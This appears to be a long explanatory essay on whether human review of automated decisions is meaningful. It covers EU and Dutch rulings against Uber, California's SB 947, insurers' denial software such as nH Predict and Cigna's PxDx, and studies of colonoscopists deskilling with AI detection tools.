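Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing one's livelihood is clearly significant, so disputes over deactivation are usually about whether a person took a real part in the decision.

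Under the article's exceptions, a company may decide by software alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Four Uber drivers relied on Article 22 after Uber permanently blocked their accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*, Uber told the Amsterdam court of first instance that two members of its risk team had to agree on every such deactivation. The court accepted this account in March 2021 and concluded that the decisions were not fully automated. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that Dutch courts treat uncontested statements as proven, and the drivers had not contested Uber's. The ruling therefore settled little about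 what the two employees had actually done.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had decided their cases at its office in Kraków, without any personal contact with them, and had told the court nothing about the qualifications or knowledge of the staff involved. According to Eurofound (2023), the court found that the reviews were only a symbolic act. More exactly, Uber had to prove that they were more than that and failed to, though two people in Kraków may well have studied the files conscientiously.

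The fourth driver (plaintiff 3 in the case) had a different outcome. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, notes that Uber's message to this driver described the behaviour that led to the deactivation, while its messages to the other three gave no specific details. A specific message is only weak evidence that a person has looked at a case, because software can also fill in the date of a trip and the name of a rule.

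The court decided two related cases on the same day. In one, British drivers had asked Uber how it matched them with passengers, set fares upfront and calculated their ratings. In the other, drivers had asked Ola about its fraud probability score, earning profile and allocation of journeys, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* sets out. The court held that Uber's automated matching and pricing, and the profiles and scores Ola used in allocating work, affected drivers enough to entitle them to an explanation. It also held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information drivers needed to understand the decisions.

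Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two of the dismissed drivers the information, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

### When a score is already the decision

In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a meaningful review should be done by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The reviewer with thirty seconds has the authority, but she sees only a score. A court that followed the guidelines would probably treat her approval as a token gesture and the deactivation as solely automated. According to PPC Land (2026), the Dutch data protection authority added in a 2025 draft that reviewers must use their power to overrule the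 software when a case warrants it.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a less straightforward case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline, because it considered the method a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

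The court held that the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. A poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have had no effective right to an explanation, because SCHUFA would say it had made no decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

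The judgment concerned two companies, but its reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly within a single company. A platform reviewer who has only a fraud score is bound to draw strongly on it. The platform would then need one of the exceptions in Article 22, and if it relied on the contract exception, the driver could ask for human intervention. A second reviewer with the same score and thirty seconds to consider it would presumably not meet that requirement.

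It is harder to tell when a better-informed reviewer relies too much on the software. Suppose she confirms 99 of every 100 deactivations it proposes. She may be approving almost all of them regardless of merit, or the software may be right 99 times in 100, and the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which. A platform could find out by mixing in some proposed deactivations it knows to be wrong and counting how many she rejects.

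### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch authority did not need such a test in its largest case against Uber, because it found no human reviewer. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000 over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers and came to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, no human was involved in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about these decisions.

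Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the finding about ratings. It also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That count leaves out temporary suspensions and other years, so the fine per driver it implies, about €6.5 million, is misleading. The fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%. PPC Land reports that, according to the authority, Uber has since stopped the practice.

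Even a brief suspension can matter, because a driver who cannot work for three days loses three days' income whether or not a person later clears her. The company's argument for suspending first is strongest when fraud is costly and quick. It is weakest when the reason is a low average rating, because the rating took months to build up and the company can wait another day for someone to read the reviews.

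Drivers are also challenging decisions that no person could practically review one by one. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has brought a class action claiming that Uber breaches Article 22 by allocating rides and setting pay automatically. Oxera, a consultancy it hired, estimated that 48% of the Dutch drivers in its data were earning less per hour than before, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In Britain the share was 66.7% and the average loss £5,337, according to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the writ. These figures are preliminary and come from one side of the lawsuit. They are also based on data from drivers who requested their own records, and those drivers may have fared worse than others.

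If Article 22 covers each ride offer, Uber cannot comply by having a person approve every match, because passengers would wait too long. It would have to show that automated matching is necessary for its contracts with drivers, which WIE International denies, and offer human review afterwards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could decide by software alone even where a human could have made the decision. This would make the exception for decisions necessary for a contract easier to use.

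### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 avoids the argument over "solely" for the most serious decisions. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful. It protects self-employed workers as well as employees. The temporary blocks in the Uber case, even brief ones, would therefore need a human decision, and a platform that wants to block accounts for fraud at night will need someone on duty.

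Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how automated decisions affect the people who work for them. Platforms must employ enough staff to do this. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for using that authority. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps such as changing the system or ceasing to use it.

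This protection lowers *R*, the penalty for refusing in the earlier inequality, but it does not give our reviewer more time or anything to read. She may also not qualify for it, because the directive protects people charged with overseeing and evaluating the systems, and a platform might argue that she only clears individual cases.

She could satisfy a literal reading of the rule that a human must decide, since no account closes until she presses a button. The dismissal at Andon Market would also pass that test. A court could reasonably hold that she has not really made a decision, but the directive does not specify how much attention a decision requires.

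Article 11 gives the worker a better argument. The platform must send her a written statement of reasons by the day a suspension or termination takes effect, and name a contact person who is able and authorised to discuss the decision. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to give a precise and substantiated reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, compensate her. A score alone is not much of a reason, so someone at the platform has to find out which trips raised it. But this may happen only after the worker has lost her income, and only if she asks for a review.

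Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law (Ius Laboris, *EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026), and some are a long way from doing so. The German government had published no draft by 28 September, three days after the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, asked it for a bill (Eurofound, 2026). Ireland had begun work on its legislation by March (Arthur Cox, *A Practical Roadmap For Employer Compliance With The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). The law firm CMS's undated *From gig to guarantee* reports that Hungary has taken no steps. A directive binds governments, so a German courier generally cannot enforce it against a private platform until Germany passes a law. She can already rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly.

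### Foodinho and the quality of the algorithm

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had used the GDPR to demand some of these safeguards years earlier. In 2021 it fined Foodinho €2.6 million over its treatment of about 19,000 couriers. It objected to the excellence score, which governed access to shifts, and to the software that assigned orders during them. The company had given couriers no proper way to obtain human intervention or contest the results, and had not ensured that the scores were accurate and fair.

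The Garante opened another investigation after the press reported that the platform had sent a deactivation message to a courier who had died in a road accident during a delivery. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho a further €5 million, in a case covering more than 35,000 couriers. It ordered the company to rewrite the messages it sends when it blocks an account, to have people check the system's results regularly for accuracy, and to prevent customers' feedback from leading to discrimination.

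These orders cover errors that a reviewer of single cases would miss. If customers in one district give lower ratings to couriers with foreign names, each low average looks genuine on its own, and even a reviewer with ten minutes may approve it. Someone who compares ratings across thousands of couriers could detect the pattern. But such a check does little for a driver wrongly flagged by an otherwise accurate program. Under the Garante's approach, she would still need a person who can look at her own trips, which our reviewer cannot do.

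### California's law on dismissal by software

California's Senate Bill 947 became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had called the bill the first of its kind in the United States. Under the statute's text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. An employer may not use output that it cannot corroborate or that its reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

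This addresses the thirty-second review more clearly than the European texts do. The reviewer cannot corroborate the score by looking at it again, because the score is the output. She needs the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses.

The statute allows the human reviewer to rely on the same data the software used. Suppose a faulty location signal shows a driver taking a three-mile detour that she never took. The software flags the trip, and the reviewer opens the map and sees the detour. The reviewer can honestly say that the data corroborate the score, although both rest on the same faulty signal. The review could take thirty seconds, because the statute sets no minimum time. An earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and that requirement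 would have made such a quick review much harder to defend.

The earlier version also covered deactivation and barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main data for employment decisions. The final text protects an "employee" where earlier drafts protected a "worker", and its rules on human review no longer mention deactivation. This probably excludes most app drivers in California, such as Uber's, because Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020, lets platforms treat them as independent contractors. The right to corroboration would still cover an Amazon picker in the state.

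If an employee does qualify and it is clear that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Uber lost in Amsterdam on much the same point. But the statute does not define "primarily", so an employer could say that the score was only one of several factors, and would then owe neither corroboration nor the written notice that the law otherwise requires.

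The statute does not protect the reviewer as explicitly as the EU directive does. It forbids retaliation against an employee for helping to enforce it, and a reviewer whose employer punished her for refusing to corroborate a dismissal could argue that this provision covers her.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation, or $63,000 for 126 wrongful dismissals if each counts as one violation. Reviewing those cases at ten minutes each would take only 21 hours, so the penalty could make review worthwhile if the state caught every violation. A company that expects the state to catch one in a hundred has less reason to review them. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages in court, but the legislature removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages themselves.

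## Health insurers: reviewers who sign the software's decision

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, but in many states a doctor employed by the insurer must review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. The doctor is qualified, can open the patient's file, and has the formal authority to disagree with the software. Even so, the software's output seems to have determined the outcome of many cases at two large companies.

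The first case comes from *Medicare Advantage*, in which private insurers provide cover under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. The insurers receive a fixed payment per member, so they gain when they pay for less care. They often require *prior authorisation*, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. They made nearly 53 million such decisions in 2024, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays hospitals and doctors directly, rarely requires prior authorisation.

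### A forecast with a target attached

naviHealth manages the care that patients receive after leaving hospital, and several Medicare Advantage insurers use it. UnitedHealth Group, the parent company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought it in 2020. Its program nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care she should need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers.

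*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes one such forecast. A patient entered a nursing facility in June 2019, and nH Predict projected a need for 16.6 days of care based on similar patients. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied coverage on the 17th day. The patient was probably Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, whose story opened a 2023 investigation by the health news site STAT. According to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for STAT's series, Walter's forecast was also 16.6 days and her insurer also stopped paying on the 17th. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, so the best-known case against nH Predict did not involve UnitedHealthcare.

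A forecast of this kind cannot be right for every patient. Among patients given an estimate of 16.6 days, some may be ready to leave after ten days and others after thirty. These errors do little harm if the people using the forecast are free to depart from it.

In its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, STAT says naviHealth's staff had an overall target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. It also says staff faced dismissal if they did not stick closely to the algorithm's forecasts.

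A calculation with invented numbers shows how strict that is. Suppose a care coordinator has 50 patients, each with a forecast of 16 days, for a total of 800 days and a margin of eight. One patient who needs nine extra days puts her over the margin unless somebody else leaves early. Suppose also that the forecasts are right on average and that patients' needs vary independently around them with a standard deviation of six days. The total then has a standard deviation of 6 × √50, or about 42 days. If she let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary, she would finish within the eight-day margin only about 15% of the time. She would overshoot it about 43% of the time, even if neither she nor the program made an error.

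She can meet the target reliably only by making the stays follow the forecast. The threat of dismissal gives her more to lose by refusing, as in the earlier inequality, so the forecast becomes an instruction, though nobody has called it one. The target also spoils the evidence about the program's accuracy. If payment ends on day 17, as forecast, many patients will leave that day, and the forecast will look accurate in the records.

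UnitedHealth and naviHealth repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025), UnitedHealthcare said that only medical directors, not AI, make coverage decisions, and that they follow Medicare's criteria. It said its clinical support staff use the naviHealth tool to suggest the care a patient should receive in the facility and after going home, and to help patients, families and providers plan the next step. The company called the lawsuit's allegations unfounded and said they mischaracterised its clinicians' work.

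This reply and STAT's report can both be true. A medical director may sign every denial while a coordinator with a target influences which cases reach the director, and when. It would help to know how often medical directors extended a stay beyond the forecast.

A shorter stay is not necessarily worse, either. The subcommittee's staff acknowledge studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less care after leaving hospital than patients in traditional Medicare and did as well or better, for example by returning to hospital less often. Those studies, which mostly use data from 2018 or earlier, suggest that some of the care insurers avoid is unnecessary, but they cannot show that a coordinator with a 1% margin is cutting the right days.

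### Signing without opening the file

Cigna, another large insurer, used simpler software. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum described its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. Cigna lists the illnesses for which it accepts each test or procedure. When a claim arrives for a test that a patient has already had, a program checks the diagnosis against this list. If the diagnosis is not listed for that test, the program marks the claim for denial and passes it to a medical director, who signs such denials in batches.

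Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company documents. A former Cigna doctor said 50 claims took ten seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors over the two months.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. Former executives said a conventional denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor read the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore simply paid many small claims.

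Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list after its staff estimated, in a 2014 internal presentation, that doing so would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than a conventional review would have cost. The denials were therefore worth making only if nobody read the files, which PxDx made possible.

One medical director's name went on 121,000 denials in two months. A patient can learn something about her claim from a doctor's signature only if the doctor would have refused to sign the denial of a different claim. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds cannot tell one claim from another, so the patient gets the same result as if the program had sent the letter. The signature helps the company legally by letting it say that a doctor made the decision, but it also exposes the doctor to blame for a system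 that other people designed.

A reasonable defence of PxDx is that the medical judgement went into making the list, which the program applies to every claim alike. Muney said the system picked out claims that Cigna had a right to deny, for care it considered unneeded or even harmful. Medicare also blocks wrongly coded claims automatically, though not on medical grounds. But someone still has to notice the exceptions that the list omits.

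Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was one of them. He had bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor cited van Terheyden's records, so reviewers can make poor decisions even when they open the file.

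Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the system automatically approves claims submitted with the correct diagnosis codes. It denied that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to give details. It also said that the review takes place after treatment, so it results in no denials of care.

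That last point is correct, and it makes PxDx less dangerous than stopping payment for a nursing home while the patient is still there. A person who has just had to pay $350 may still hesitate to have the next test. Cigna's account of the system's purpose is less convincing for the nerve test because, according to the 2014 presentation, the company was already paying for it in all conditions without review. The number of claims PxDx approves is unknown.

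A former official said Cigna's lawyers had cleared the idea, though the official thought it might fall into a legal grey area. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who truly rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's rules. The regulator was responding to a reporter's description and had not investigated Cigna.

### What reversals on appeal can show

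People who distrust these systems often cite the share of appealed denials that are overturned. Plaintiffs in the main lawsuit against UnitedHealth allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. Social media posts have called the 90% figure an "error rate". At the alleged rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials that nobody re-examined. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest, or a relative with time to pursue them, so the 90% figure is not a reliable estimate for everyone else.

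The US health department's inspector general has better data. Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They denied 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them. When patients appealed its denials, insurers reversed 97%.

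These figures cover decisions about whether a patient may enter a facility, while nH Predict is best known for forecasting how long a patient will stay, so they are not the program's error rate. Of every 100 denials, 18 led to an appeal and about 17 to a reversal. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17% of the denials were mistaken, and the share could be as high as 99%.

A reversal might also reflect new information, such as a therapist's notes that the hospital had failed to send. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare's staff discussed how to avoid such reversals by collecting adequate clinical information at the start. But a reviewer who lacks a document can ask for it before she refuses. Insurers also reversed a much smaller share of appealed denials for two more intensive kinds of care: 36% for long-term hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to the American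 Hospital Association. The 95% for nursing facilities therefore suggests a particular problem with the first review.

Checking a sample of all denials, appealed or not, avoids the bias of looking only at those people chose to appeal. The inspector general did this for denials from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. That is far below 90%, but it would still amount to almost 85,000 wrongful refusals in a year. The figure covers all kinds of care and does not show how many of the mistakes involved software.

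### The Senate's investigation

The Senate subcommittee's staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities alone, the denial rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the overall figures it gave regulators did not show the change.

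UnitedHealthcare was also automating its reviews. In April 2021 an internal committee learned that tests of an "auto authorization model" had sped up reviews and increased the share of denials. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against the treatment that the original review had missed. That may well be right, since software can be good at finding an overlooked line in a long file. The staff had no independent check of those cases, and the committee tentatively approved the model a month later.

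The documents do not prove that software caused the rise in denials. All three insurers said that their programs could only approve requests and that a human had to make any final denial. The staff warned that reviewers might still feel pressure to follow the software. This could happen if a program approves every request it classifies as straightforward, because a doctor then sees only the rest and may treat a request's arrival on her desk as a reason to refuse it. At CVS, reviewers could also see the program's recommendations, although the company said it did not direct them to look.

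Humana's case suggests that an insurer can get similar results from people. The staff found no evidence of how far Humana used software to deny requests. In late 2021 a senior medical director led two training sessions on long-term hospitals for more than 100 reviewers, and in both the correct answer to the sample case was to deny admission. Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. Starting from 2020 makes the rise look larger, because Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic. The 2022 rate was only 7% above the 2019 rate.

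In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that the company had reversed 99.7% of appealed nursing-facility denials. They argued that the problem had, if anything, grown worse, because the company's denial rate for these facilities had risen from 12.6% in 2022 to 12.9% in June 2024. A difference of 0.3 percentage points between a full year and a single month is better described as no change. The gap with other insurers is stronger evidence of a problem, since UnitedHealthcare refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. The senators asked whether the company still barred software from making final denials, and what it had done since October 2025 to keep software from unduly influencing its clinicians.

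### The lawsuits and California's law

The lawsuit that alleges the 90% reversal rate is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law blocked most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because he could resolve them by reading the insurance documents.

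The contract claims depend on what UnitedHealthcare promised its members about how it would make decisions. A court may therefore have to consider how much a doctor must contribute for a decision to count as the doctor's own, much as the Amsterdam judges did with Uber's reviewers. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information on how nH Predict was built, whether the company meant it to replace doctors, and what savings it had expected from buying naviHealth. By October the case was moving towards a decision on whether it could proceed as a class action. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that similar suits were pending against Humana, over nH Predict, and Cigna, over PxDx.

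Tunheim's ruling did not decide whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement, so that remains an allegation. The evidence for the 1% target is internal documents and former employees' accounts that STAT obtained. The denial rates come from UnitedHealthcare, which supplied them to the Senate.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (Senate Bill 1120), which took effect in January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer's software may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and it may not base its output solely on data about a group.

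A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds could hardly claim to have considered each patient's history. A forecast drawn only from similar patients would also break the rule on group data. But an insurer could comply by adding the patient's own records to the calculation, and still give its staff a target. The act probably does little for Medicare Advantage members, because federal law overrides most state regulation of their plans.

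### Medicare's own trial

In January 2026 the federal Medicare agency began to test AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare. The six-year trial, called WISeR, runs in six states and covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. The agency chose treatments it considers prone to waste or fraud. Medicare's average payment per skin-substitute service, for example, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*.

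Six companies, one in each state, use software to check requests against Medicare's existing rules, and a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay. The companies receive a share of the savings from denied claims. The agency says it will penalise them for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026). Appeals are a weak safeguard if most patients never make one, because a company could refuse many valid requests and still have few appeals.

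Researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that they found 15.0% fewer visits for the steroid injections and 19.5% fewer for the other treatments in the first six months. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services that did not need authorisation, so the new requirement probably caused the fall. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

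The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of AI, because the six states introduced prior authorisation and the software together, while the other states had neither. Some of the fall may come from doctors who no longer bother to ask, or from patients who skip appointments. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road to get one injection and skipped another appointment that he understood was only for paperwork. A state with prior authorisation but no AI would make a better comparison.

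Cohere Health, which handles requests in Texas, says its technology automates approvals and never denies care. Federal and company officials estimated that only 62% of requests there succeeded at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. If Cohere is right, clinicians refused or returned the other 38%, and how long they spent on each matters a great deal. Within three months, the agency had asked at least four of the six companies for explanations or plans to correct their performance, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing it. The agency cited late responses, technical failures and poor communication with providers.

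In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the agency should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it, Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. Senate Democrats tried to end the trial in the summer but lost on a party-line vote. The agency plans to add more treatments to the trial and to exempt providers who reliably follow the rules from having to request authorisation.

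## Doctors who work with detection software: deference and loss of skill

An insurer's doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds has no opinion of her own to compare with the software's output. A doctor who uses detection software during a colonoscopy can form one, because she steers the camera, watches the same video that the program analyses, and can see whether a marked patch is a growth or just a fold. If software still changes what such doctors notice, lack of time and information cannot be the whole explanation.

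Detection software can affect a doctor in two ways that people often confuse. *Deference* is a form of automation bias in which the doctor accepts the software's mistakes while using it. *Deskilling* means that she finds less without the software than she did before she started using it. Either can occur without the other. A trainee with no skill to lose can defer on her first day, and an experienced doctor who questions every suggestion may still get out of practice at searching unaided.

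Deference and deskilling also need different tests. Researchers can measure deference by giving doctors wrong suggestions and counting how many they accept. Measuring deskilling means taking the software away and comparing how the doctors perform with how they performed before they used it, which is harder to arrange in a working clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study.

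### The Polish colonoscopies

That study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and that she can usually remove on the spot. Her *adenoma detection rate* is the proportion of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

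Four Polish clinics installed detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software analyses colonoscopy video live and marks suspicious spots on the screen. It came on automatically on randomly scheduled days and stayed off on the others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from about three months before installation with those from the software-free days in the three months after it. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies with the software to give the doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

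Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After it arrived, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. On days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%.

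Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software's prompts become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without them. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when detection software was running. Romańczyk pointed to a lack of training, telling Michigan Public (2025), "No one told us how to use AI."

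Detection of the most dangerous growths did not appear to fall. Doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, and six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out a change in either direction.

### What else changed that winter

The doctors had more work in the second period. The clinics did 1,382 eligible colonoscopies, up 74% from 795 in the first period, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the clinics used the freed capacity for patients on the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors might have found fewer adenomas just because they were tired or hurried. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting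 the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which would be the obvious way to check.

Differences in age can explain only a little of the fall. Younger people have fewer adenomas, and the patients' median age was 62 in the first period and 59 in the second. Doctors found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60 and 35.6% of older ones, a difference of about 21 points. For age alone to lower the overall rate by six points, the share of older patients would have to fall by about 29 points, and the medians suggest a much smaller shift. The second group also included more men, which should have raised the rate. But people from a waiting list may differ in ways the records don't capture, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

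Chance may have made the first period look unusually good. The two clinics with the highest initial rates, 29.4% and 39.7%, fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points, while the other two fell less. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the rate for the 14 men only from 25.2% to 22.4%. Very good results in one quarter tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (*regression to the mean*), and the researchers acknowledge that this could account for the large falls. The doctors who were best at detection may also have lost more skill because they had more of it to begin with.

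Detection was also lower than expected on the days with software. In randomised trials, the product these clinics used raised detection by about 26%, according to *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pooled 48 trials. If the doctors had searched as well as before while using the software, their detection rate should have been about 36%. It was 25.3%, which was below their old unaided rate, though that difference may be due to chance. Haste, lower-risk patients, or a decline in the doctors' own searching that carried over to the assisted days could each have lowered detection both with and without the software, and the data are not enough to separate these explanations.

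Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The study's 734 assisted colonoscopies average only about 39 per doctor, not counting any screening work or the early procedures the researchers left out. If the effect is real, a lapse of attention seems more likely than a loss of skill. Doctors might recover from a lapse within weeks of working without the software.

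In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the Stanford gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou writes that the result may not carry over to American clinics, because the unaided doctors' overall rate was 25.7% and the American target is 35%. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori have since described their study as one that generates hypotheses, and asked for trials that could settle the question.

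### Two studies that found no lasting loss

Mori also worked on a Norwegian study better designed for the purpose, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

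| | Before software | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, and neither group was measurably better or worse after losing it. Between the first and last phases, six of the thirteen doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

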